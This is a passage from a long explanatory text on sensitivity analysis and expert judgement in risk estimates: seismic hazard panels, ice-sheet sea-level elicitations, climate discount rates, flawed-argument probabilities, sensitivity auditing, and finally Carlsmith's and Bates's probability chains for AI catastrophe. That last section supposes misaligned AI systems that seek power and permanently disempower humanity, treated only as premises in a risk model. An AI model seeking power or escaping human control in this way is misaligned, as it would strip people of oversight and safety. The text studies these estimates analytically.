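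DOE's final rule used the median curves from both studies, leaving Expert 5 out of Livermore's. It then applied a correction factor of 1.65 or 1.80, depending on the hazard category, to get a "pseudo-mean". DOE did this because its safety goals referred to mean probabilities and it didn't trust either study's mean. For a site with only Livermore results, DOE told engineers to divide the median by 1.2 if it included Expert 5 and to use it unchanged if it did not. Using the median therefore removed much of Expert 5's influence, even when he was included.

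DOE got a stable number by using medians. But medians ignore the tail, so using them is reasonable only if the analyst has reason to doubt the tail, as DOE did here.

### The 1997 committee

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993, at first to reconcile the two studies. The committee soon decided that writing a better procedure would be more useful. Its seven members concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that hazard studies differed mainly because of how analysts had gathered and combined expert opinion, rather than because of the underlying science.

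SSHAC mainly changed the question put to experts. It wanted panel members to act as evaluators, who judge all the credible models, including rivals to their own, rather than as proponents, who argue for one. In the first stage, each expert gives an estimate and an uncertainty range after hearing the evidence for every model. In the second, each expert estimates what the whole scientific community would say if everyone had the same information. A facilitator runs the meetings, combines the answers and takes responsibility for the result.

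Experts can agree more easily when they weight all the models than when they must choose one. At SSHAC's trial workshops, the ground-motion experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one, but when they spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar. Nobody could check those weights against actual earthquakes, so the workshops did not show whether the weights were accurate.

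SSHAC also wanted experts to see the consequences of their answers before making them final. Seismologists commonly describe how often earthquakes of magnitude M or more occur with the formula

log₁₀ N = p − q × M

where N is the number per year. Suppose the record shows one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years, and an expert thinks q could be 0.8 or 1.0. To match the record, p must be 2.2 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. An earthquake of magnitude 7 or more then happens about once in 2,500 years or once in 10,000.

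If the analyst samples p and q separately, half the draws pair the wrong values. With p at 3.0 and q at 0.8, the large earthquake happens once in 400 years, and the average rate over all four combinations is three times what it should be. An expert who sees the implied curve can easily spot the mistake, because that pair also predicts six times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes as the record contains. Budnitz and colleagues report that earlier studies had problems because they collected these two parameters without showing experts the implied curve.

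### When equal weights are fair

SSHAC preferred equal weights because they avoid an argument about who is the best expert. But it set three conditions for using them:

1. The experts rely on separate evidence, which is almost impossible, or they all share the same evidence to the same degree.
2. They are equally credible as evaluators.
3. Together they are an unbiased sample of the wider scientific community.

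The facilitator tries to create these conditions by choosing the panel carefully, giving everyone the same data and holding long discussions. A panel can also agree in advance on grounds for removing a member. For a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the grounds included promoting only one theory and repeatedly arriving unprepared.

The third condition deals with people like Expert 5. SSHAC defines an outlier as someone whose interpretation is far from everyone else's *and* who can't support it with solid data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would occur throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, that expert would represent a fifth of the opinion, but the proper weight would be 1/100 if nobody else among a hundred specialists agreed.

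Budnitz and colleagues also give a less drastic calculation. Suppose one of n panel members insists on a single model. Adding n − 1 experts from the wider community, one for each of the other members' views, would give the proponent a weight of 1/(2n − 1) and each of the other positions twice that. For a panel of five, the weights are 1/9 and 2/9.

These choices have a large effect at the invented site:

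| Weight on the fifth expert | Mean exceedances per 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1/5, equal weights | 10 |
| 1/9, one proponent in a community of nine | 6.7 |
| 1/100, one specialist in a hundred | 2.9 |
| 0, excluded | 2.5 |

With the expert's weight at 1/100, the mean is close to the mean with the expert excluded, so SSHAC's method can nearly remove an expert without officially doing so. The sponsors welcomed this as better than "stiff adherence to an equal weighting scheme" that lets one outlier drive the result.

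The method's weakness is that it measures how common a view is, and agreement did not predict performance in Cooke's 40 panels. A correct new idea may also have only one supporter at first. SSHAC's second criterion gives some protection, because a lone expert with good data isn't an outlier, but the facilitator and the rest of the panel judge whether the data are good.

SSHAC also advises against spending effort to reduce an expert's weight when this would hardly change the answer. Unusually low estimates seldom move the mean much, so in practice analysts scrutinize the high ones. This bias is a concern in a hazard study, even if it is small, and analysts can avoid it by also testing the reasoning behind the lowest estimates.

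Sometimes SSHAC would abandon fixed weights. If two experts disagree because one accepts a piece of evidence and the other rejects it, the facilitator might decide that the evidence is irrelevant at low values but credible at moderate ones. The facilitator then draws a combined curve that follows different experts over different ranges, shows it to the experts and publishes the reasons. This uses more information than an average but gives the facilitator much more influence.

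### Criticisms and current practice

The National Research Council reviewed the procedure for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In its *Summary and Conclusions*, the Council praised the facilitated workshops and the separation of proponents from evaluators, but was not sure that experts can assess the views of a whole scientific community on every relevant issue. This doubt is central to the method, because the weight of 1/100 depends on somebody knowing what the other 99 experts think.

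The reviewers also thought that some of the recommended statistics were too sophisticated for the data. They suggested combining opinions by judgement may be at least as valid as doing it by formula. They had asked SSHAC to document how it drew lessons from earlier studies, and they complained that its report cited only Livermore's and EPRI's. The full procedure was expensive, so they expected only major critical facilities to use it.

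Differences remained after the 1990s revisions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS-update and the 1998-TIP studies* found that mean hazards from two later studies of the Watts Bar site in Tennessee differed by a factor of six at high levels of shaking. When both studies used the same ground-motion model, the gap fell to about a factor of two. Most of the disagreement still came from ground motion, which the original Livermore report had named as the main source of uncertainty.

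The NRC still uses the SSHAC process. Its 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes four levels of study of increasing cost and complexity. At Level 4, a panel of experts gives separate evaluations, which the facilitator combines. At Level 3, a smaller team questions proponents and other specialists at workshops and builds the model itself. The original guidance concentrated on Level 4, but the 2018 guidelines draw on extensive experience with Level 3. Analysts now aim to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", so they judge a view by whether it is defensible instead of by how many people hold it. This change answers part of the National Research Council's objection.

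A Level 3 study from 2008 to 2011 produced a new model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. The model replaced those that industry and government had used since the late 1980s, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*. The NRC asked nuclear plants to reassess their hazards with the new model.

For more than 15 years, however, analysts often did not apply the SSHAC process to how the soil and rock beneath a site change the shaking. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2*, applied it to this step at two test sites. They found that the step contributed at least as much uncertainty as the earthquake sources and ground-motion models.

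### Experts on ice sheets

Sea-level researchers have had a similar argument about the upper tail. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (2013), Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used Cooke's performance weights to combine specialists' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2100. The combined estimate had a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm.

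In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (2015), Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal objected that the experts had disagreed strongly and that a few of them had shaped the high end of the combined estimate. The result also depended on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, which nobody had asked the experts about. Using a method less sensitive to outliers, de Vries and van de Wal obtained a high-end estimate of 53 cm from the same answers, with a range of 38 to 77 cm to show how far the experts differed.

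A pooled 95th percentile x is the value that satisfies

Σ wᵢ × P(rise > x, according to expert i) = 0.05

Suppose nine of ten equally weighted experts think a rise above 60 cm is impossible, and the tenth sees a 50% chance of more than 100 cm. The pooled chance of more than 100 cm is 5%, so the pooled 95th percentile is 100 cm. The typical expert's 95th percentile is below 60 cm. A planner who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right would use the pooled figure. The typical expert's figure shows what most specialists believe.

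Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended the original approach in a 2016 reply. Typical percentiles tend to give too narrow a range, but performance weights also have a mixed record, and they scored lower than equal weights on one ice-sheet panel. The critics were therefore right to want the disagreement shown clearly, although 53 cm is a poor substitute for 84 cm when planning for the worst 5% of outcomes.

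A larger exercise followed, with 22 experts, which Bamber and colleagues published in 2019 as *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. The headline results again used performance weights:

| Warming | Median rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The smaller the panel, the more one expert can shift the tail of the average. With equal weights, each of 22 experts has 4.5% of the weight, which is less than the 5% above the 95th percentile. One expert therefore cannot push that percentile above the highest value the rest of the panel considers possible, but two together can. On a panel of fewer than 20, one expert can do so alone, because each has more than 5% of the weight.

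Performance weights remove this protection, because they can give one person far more than 5%. They compensate for that only if the test questions identify people who are better at judging ice sheets. Nane and Cooke's analysis of this panel casts doubt on this, because the questions mattered far more than the experts. Someone planning a sea wall should therefore ask for the 95th percentile under both sets of weights, and again with each of the most heavily weighted experts removed in turn.

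## When the dispute is about values or the form of the model

Varying a model's parameters does not settle disputes about values, and it cannot detect disputes about steps that the model leaves out. Many catastrophe models, for example, contain a number for how much a loss in 2100 should count for people deciding today. No measurement will ever show what that number should be, whereas by 2100 somebody will know how far the ice sheets raised the sea. A step that the model leaves out has no number to vary.

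### The discount rate

Economists compare present costs with future harm by discounting, which shrinks a future amount by r per cent for each year of delay. A formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey gives the rate as

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the pure rate of time preference, the discount applied to future welfare only because it is in the future. John Q (2006) points out in *Sensitivity analysis* that distant benefits also go to different people. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

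In 2006 the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, recommended strong and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which give a rate of 1.4% a year. William Nordhaus of Yale University favoured a slower start. His values were 1.5%, 2 and about 2%, which give 5.5%. The table starts from Stern's values and changes them to Nordhaus's, first singly and then together:

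| Change to Stern's values | r | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| δ from 0.1% to 1.5% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| η from 1 to 2 | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| g from 1.3% to 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| All three | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The two economists' valuations differ by a factor of 53. Time preference, which John Q calls the crucial parameter, has the largest effect by itself, but it accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates. The other 2.7 come from the product of η and g.

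Only one of the three inputs, g, is a plain forecast. Most of the argument over δ is moral. Stern saw no reason to count people's welfare for less because they are born later, while Mityakov and Rühl (2009) argue that a rate close to zero discriminates against people alive now. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year is itself an estimate of catastrophe risk, the chance that humanity will not be there to benefit. It implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction within a century.

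Nordhaus based his discount rate on what investors earn. If other investments return 5.5% a year, a climate project that returns 1.4% leaves our descendants poorer than they would be if we invested the money elsewhere and gave them the proceeds. This argument is weak at the last step because nobody has promised to hand over the proceeds. Market returns also reflect how people treat their own money, which is not the same as what they owe to others.

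Counting deaths instead of dollars still requires a choice of δ. The invented model R = a × b × c counts a death in 99 years the same as a death tomorrow, which sets δ to zero. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the century and the protective programme is paid for at the start. Stern's δ then lowers the mean of R from 0.0033 to 0.0032, still above the threshold of 0.003, but Nordhaus's lowers it to 0.0017, and the programme is no longer worth its cost.

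### Stern's own sensitivity analysis

Stern published a sensitivity analysis after critics attacked his results, and he took it as evidence that the results were robust. Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres disputed this in *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* (2010). They reconstructed the calculation and argued that Stern's picture of the losses in GDP per person was missing points and that the full spread was very large. Stern had conceded that changing the assumptions had an important effect, but Saltelli argued in *Sensitivity auditing* (2011) that Stern should have admitted that everything changed a lot.

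They made the same criticism of Nordhaus. Neither side had varied all its assumptions together in a designed analysis, and both took highly uncertain numbers at face value over two centuries. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) write that both sides therefore appeared to use models to project moral positions they already held. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and argues that the uncertainty rules out any meaningful conclusion about how urgent action is. Saltelli (2024), in *Models*, still holds that the uncertainty is too large for making decisions.

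The technical complaint is sound, but people can still make a decision, and waiting is one too. A wide spread of losses can favour action because the expected loss depends on the upper tail. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) even argues that Stern understated the urgency.

Treating the discount rate as an uncertain number also mixes ignorance with moral disagreement. Someone who has settled on a value of δ can ignore the spread in results that comes from other people's choices of δ. The remaining uncertainty about climate damage may be small enough for them to act on.

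### Economists and philosophers

Experts are less divided on the discount rate than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommended rate was 2%, which more than three quarters found acceptable. At that rate, $1 million of damage in a century is worth $138,000 today, which is much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's. The experts disagreed more about the rate's components. For δ, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%.

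A later survey by Frikk Nesje, Drupp and colleagues included philosophers. Its main result is its title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023).

People who agree on a discount rate for different reasons can disagree once growth changes, as it may in the scenarios a catastrophe model covers. Suppose growth is 2%, and one person chooses a δ of 0 and an η of 1, while another chooses a δ of 1% and an η of 0.5. Both get a discount rate of 2%. If a catastrophe then stopped growth, the first would use a rate of zero and the second 1%, and their valuations of damage a century later would differ by a factor of 2.7.

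### Averaging values or showing them separately

Reasonable arguments support averaging a parameter like δ across experts. A government has to use some figure, and a survey average is less arbitrary than one analyst's preference. A person who is unsure what we owe to future people can also assign probabilities to several values of δ, much as they would for an uncertain fact.

An analyst who averages should average the present values, not the discount rates. With equal weights on Stern and Nordhaus, $1 million of damage in a century is worth $127,000 today, equivalent to using a single rate of 2.1%. Averaging the two rates gives 3.45% and a value of $34,000. As with arithmetic pooling of risk estimates, the expert with the highest valuation dominates the average. This effect grows over longer periods, and the equivalent single rate falls to 1.75% over two centuries.

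The case against averaging is that the weights have no clear meaning. A weight on a forecaster can represent the chance that the forecaster is right, which later events may confirm, but no event will show who is right about δ. Expertise in economics also doesn't make someone an authority on duties to the unborn. Saltelli's *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment* quotes Andrew Stirling's advice to give results as ranges whose ends reflect the starting assumptions of different interested parties.

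Reporting separate results is the better default, because readers can average them but can't recover them from an average. The analyst can give one result for each value of δ and η while still sampling growth and the other factual parameters within each. A break-even value also helps. Spending $50,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in a century is worthwhile at any discount rate below 3.0%, which includes Stern's rate and the survey median but not Nordhaus's.

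### The chance that the argument is wrong

A discount rate at least appears in the formula. A mistake in the reasoning behind a model has no symbol and no range. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives only the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

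P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe if it does, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in ten million. The total is then about 100 times the reported figure, and refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would lower it by only 1%. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both probabilities, which gives an added risk of one in a million.

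A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion could be far too low and only very slightly too high. The correction therefore matters mainly for tiny probabilities, and would hardly change Grilo's estimate of a 3.3% chance of a large nuclear war.

The chance that the argument itself is wrong matters a great deal for Fouchier's estimate of less than one laboratory escape in 33 billion years. Suppose that, if his argument fails, the risk is one escape in 800 years, which is what his critics' infection rate implies when none of his reductions are applied. A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure then raises the overall risk to about one escape in 800,000 years. The imagined regulator, who permits only work with a risk below one in a million years, would have to be more than 99.9% sure of Fouchier's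 argument to approve the work. The three accidents that his model has no branch for make such confidence hard to defend.

### Where the two added numbers could come from

Records of past errors give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws may be higher. But some retractions are for misconduct, and the figure comes from biomedicine, which may be more prone to error than physics.

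Another approach is to break the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations and consider how each could fail:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation reasonable, because hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Models can also fail when the theory is good. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory itself left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about.

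The second number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. One way to estimate it is to set the argument aside and see what the remaining evidence supports. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, allows this because it has backup arguments. Its first argument was that any microscopic black hole would quickly decay. If that failed, a second argument implied that a stable black hole would keep its electric charge, which would make its effects on stars detectable. If that failed too, the survival of very dense stars under natural bombardment showed that black holes that could quickly consume the Earth do not form.

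Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought the case incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a risk that low without an argument. But there is no evidence for a higher figure either, and assuming one by default could rule out a lot of harmless research.

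An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, shows that both numbers matter. Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument was flawed because it left out the anthropic shadow. But their corrected limit was lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not led physicists to understate the risk.

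Physicists sometimes quote far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the LHC safety case's authors spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Such a figure is a result of the calculation and is almost no guide to the total risk, which depends on the chance of a flaw. Nobody can estimate well the chance of a flaw or the chance of disaster if there is one, so the analyst can instead report how small the product of the two must be for the decision to stand, and let readers judge whether that is believable.

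### Alternative models and switches

The most direct way to reduce the chance of a hidden flaw is to build another model and run it alongside the first. If two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed in one case in a million. But modellers read the same papers and use the same data, so their models can share flaws. If a tenth of the flaws are common to both models, both will be flawed in about one case in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if the flaws were independent.

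Differences between models are easier to interpret than agreement. *Climate Models as Economic Guides* gives the example of 12 climate models whose forecasts for English summer rainfall late this century ranged from a 60% fall to a 10% rise. A single model would not have revealed that range. But the range isn't a probability distribution, because the 12 models weren't a random sample of possible models.

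Analysts can also include the choice of model in a global sensitivity analysis. They add an input, which Razavi and colleagues call a trigger, whose value at each draw determines which form of the model runs. The trigger then gets sensitivity indices like any other input. Saltelli describes a study of whether to burn or bury city waste in which the uncertainty in the decision came from the choice of environmental index, not the quality of the emissions data, so money spent on better data would have been wasted.

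In the invented model, suppose some experts think that the disaster could also happen without a trigger, by accident, with a probability of 0.05 this century. The rival form is

R = (a × b + 0.05) × c

The rival form has a mean of 0.0071, compared with 0.0033 for the original. With equal weights on the two forms, the switch between them has a first-order index of only 0.08, so an analyst who looked only at variance might ignore it. But if the threshold were 0.005, the analyst would reject the programme under the original form and support it under the rival form.

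A switch between model forms needs a weight for each form, which raises the same problems as weighting experts. It also covers only forms that somebody has written down. This is a serious limit when rival models divide the same catastrophe into different steps, as models of AI risk do.

### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity auditing extends the analysis from the model to the people and choices behind it. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, give a checklist of seven rules, which amount to these questions:

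1. Does the mathematics inform readers or merely impress them?
2. What does the model assume, openly or silently?
3. Has anyone understated or exaggerated the uncertainty?
4. Did the modellers look for sensitive assumptions before their critics did?
5. Can outsiders inspect the model and run it again?
6. Does it answer the right question, and whose concerns does it leave out?
7. Did the modellers carry out a thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analysis?

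For example, after studies found more childhood leukaemia near overhead power lines, the Dutch government asked its public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the link were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of about 110. *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, by Saltelli and others, reports that an audit later found 35 assumptions behind this figure. In a workshop that included the institute's own experts, the assumptions judged most influential also had the weakest support.

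The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all was at the top of the list. The government had written it into the question, and varying the number of houses near power lines would not have exposed it. Other problematic assumptions were hidden in the epidemiological figures that the institute used as inputs. The audit didn't produce a better number, though, and its ranking relied on the participants' judgement of which assumptions mattered.

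A model with the wrong form can still have parameter ranges that look well chosen, as the safety model for Yucca Mountain did. It had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the planned repository. Water must have carried it down within decades, at roughly 3,000 millimetres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water was probably running through cracks. Sampling the original range more thoroughly would have made the model's answer more precise without correcting this error.

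Audits can also serve political ends. Saltelli admits that people can use the standard complaints, such as "you have artificially inflated uncertainty", to defend an assessment as well as to destroy one. When the White House proposed stricter rules for risk assessments in 2006, a critic objected that the aim was to slow regulators down in the name of transparency. Auditors should therefore have to disclose their assumptions and interests too.

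### Ranges chosen for the answer

An analyst can change a recommendation without touching a single central value. In the invented model, the ranges of b and c reach a factor of 5 either side of the base value. Keeping the base values and the log-uniform distributions, and changing only the width of those two ranges, gives:

| Reach of b and c either side of the base value | Mean of R | Worth its cost at 0.003? |
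|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.0018 | no |
| Factor of 5 | 0.0033 | yes |
| Factor of 10 | 0.0069 | yes |

The median stays at about 0.0015 throughout. The recommendation changes at a factor of about 4.4, so an opponent of the programme could change it by trimming the ranges only slightly. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz use "garbage in, garbage out" to describe suppressing uncertainty in the inputs to get a usable output. Saltelli quotes Stirling's version: "Precision of outputs goes up as accuracy of inputs goes down".

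An opponent can instead widen the ranges to exaggerate the uncertainty. With a factor of 10, R runs from 0.00001 to 0.2, and the opponent can say that nobody knows anything and that spending money would be premature. Saltelli and colleagues cite historians' accounts of tobacco companies exaggerating the uncertainty about smoking, and a former official's account of industry doing the same over exposure limits for beryllium, a toxic metal. The argument for waiting fails when the decision depends on expected deaths, because widening the ranges in the table raises the mean to more than twice the threshold.

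A reader can look for several signs of manipulation:

- The inputs with the narrowest ranges, or with none, are the ones that could reverse the recommendation.
- A range excludes published values without giving a reason.
- The result has more digits than the inputs can support.
- The analyst set or changed the ranges after seeing the results.
- The doubtful choices all favour the same side. Ten independent choices, each equally likely to go either way, would all favour the sponsor only about once in 1,000 cases.

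The most useful test is to rerun the model with every range widened and then narrowed by the same factor, to find the width at which the recommendation changes. If that width is close to the one the analyst chose, the choice needs a strong defence. Readers who can't rerun the model can ask the analyst for that width, and a refusal may be a sign that the recommendation depends on the chosen ranges.

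None of these signs proves bad faith. A reply to Saltelli and Funtowicz on *whether environmental modellers are wrong* points out that a partial analysis may reflect only a shortage of computing power, staff or time. It adds that accusing modellers of bad motives makes them less willing to widen their ranges. An analyst may also lean the same way on every choice out of caution, and say so openly.

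## Testing estimates of catastrophe from AI

Analysts of AI catastrophe have even less to measure than analysts of nuclear famine, because the AI systems in question may not exist yet. They usually multiply a short chain of probabilities, each estimated by judgement. In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist, searched online forums for quantified models while writing *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He found eleven, all using the same chain with different numbers.

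### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published that chain in 2021. It concerns AI systems that can plan, understand their own strategic position and outperform people at important tasks. Each premise is conditional on the ones above it, and the figures are Carlsmith's original estimates for the period up to 2070:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Overall risk if this premise were certain |
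|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems, which don't seek power in unintended ways, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 12.8% |
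| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product of the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises is 5.1%. He later raised his overall estimate to about 10%, and Bates could not find a published account of which premises had changed.

The estimate multiplies the probabilities of its premises, so changing each by the same percentage has the same effect on the total and cannot rank them. But the premises differ in how far they can rise. The alignment and disempowerment premises have the lowest probabilities, and making either one certain would multiply the risk by 2.5. Raising either to 78% would bring the total to 10%, which no other premise could do alone. Lowering any premise, however, can reduce the total. It would drop to 1% if the alignment premise fell to about 8%, or if the feasibility premise fell to about 13%.

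The ranking of the premises also depends on how much experts disagree about each one. Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, which asked reviewers for their own numbers. Their estimates for feasibility were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%, while nearly all of them put the last premise close to 100%. The last premise therefore matters little on either test. Feasibility contributed more to the reviewers' disagreement than one would expect from its modest room to rise. Carlsmith tried some alternative sets of numbers but did not vary the premises systematically.

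### Bates's survey

Bates wrote his essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at 15% and said an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans. The contest asked how likely catastrophe would be if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Bates therefore dropped Carlsmith's feasibility premise and 2070 deadline. He also added a step to exclude disasters that people cause on purpose.

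He then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts, some only marginally. Their average answers were:

| Step | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
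| The AI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Overall risk when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

On a logarithmic scale, the disempowerment step accounts for 62% of the gap between the two products, and the step about deliberate misuse accounts for another 22%. Bates therefore overstated the effect of the disempowerment step by attributing almost all of the gap to it.

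To include the spread of opinion, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations. In each of 5,000 runs, he picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, then multiplied the six answers, so a single run could combine six people's views.

The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, so the median was a little under 3%. In about 5% of runs the risk was 50% or more.

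The typical result is low because a single low draw makes the product low, and multiplying by a high draw can't raise it. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves it at 1.3%. Most runs include at least one fairly low draw, while a very high result requires high draws at every step.

### Whether the risk really fell

Bates presented 1.6% as the community's best estimate after accounting for uncertainty, and concluded that the actual risk was almost ten times lower than most experts thought. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from replacing an arithmetic mean with a geometric one. His sampling did not lower the arithmetic mean, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means, which was 18.7% before sampling. Chance variation and his replacement of answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% could shift it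 slightly.

The arithmetic mean is the right average for the probability of catastrophe, as it is for expected deaths. Bates's output is itself a probability, so the high-risk runs count in full toward the mean. The Fermi paradox is different because the output is a number of civilizations, and the question is how likely that number is to be zero. A few scenarios with billions of civilizations greatly raise the average number without making an empty galaxy less likely.

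The median can still help with planning. Bates suggested preparing one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, instead of a single strategy for a middling risk that may not exist. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to prevent a disaster. In a low-risk world, they might treat the risk from AGI roughly as they treat natural pandemics. This is a reason to find out which world we are in, even if one doesn't believe the 1.6% estimate.

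Bates compared runs with a risk below 3% with those above 35% to see which step best separates low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. The answers that differed most concerned deliberate misuse and disempowerment. Because he was studying AI that escapes control, he recommended research on whether people could contain a misaligned system. The comparison is informative, but he made it by eye from graphs, and it doesn't show how much of the variance each step explains.

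### Correlated premises

Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle" if answers to different steps are correlated. Carlsmith's premises are conditional on each other, so the chain allows for dependence between the events, but Bates's method ignores correlation between a person's estimates. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that misaligned systems are hard to contain, and drawing the two answers from different people loses that correlation.

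An invented example shows what correlation changes. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of 60%, or we are unsure whether it is 30% or 90%:

| What we know about the six steps | Mean risk | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each is exactly 60% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Each is 30% or 90%, independently | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| All are 30% or all are 90% | 26.6% | 2.0% |

Correlation raises the mean more than fivefold but does not change the geometric mean. As with the geometric pooling of experts, the geometric mean stays the same for any chain that only multiplies, so Bates's 1.6% would have been the same if he had kept each person's answers together. The objection about correlation does apply to the mean and to the share of low-risk runs, both of which matter for decisions.

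In the survey, respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying the averages. This gap is only weak evidence of positive correlation, because respondents who answered inconsistently could also produce it. Averaging each respondent's own product would distinguish the two explanations.

Bates also merged some steps, in case Carlsmith had split one event into two. The geometric mean hardly moved, which he took as a sign that the result was robust. But merging two answers from the same person cannot change the geometric mean of a product, so it would have hardly moved whether or not the result was robust. Merging did make extremely low results rarer.

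### Changing the form of the chain

In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe happens only if six things go wrong. The AI researcher Nate Soares starts from the opposite assumption, that catastrophe is the default and many things must go right to prevent it. If survival requires six successes with a probability of 60% each, the risk of catastrophe is 95.3%. If the probability of each success is instead equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the geometric mean of the chance of survival falls to 2.0%, which seems to raise the risk to 98%. In Carlsmith's version, the same kind of uncertainty seemed to lower the risk. The arithmetic mean is unchanged by the uncertainty in both versions, which is another reason to prefer it.

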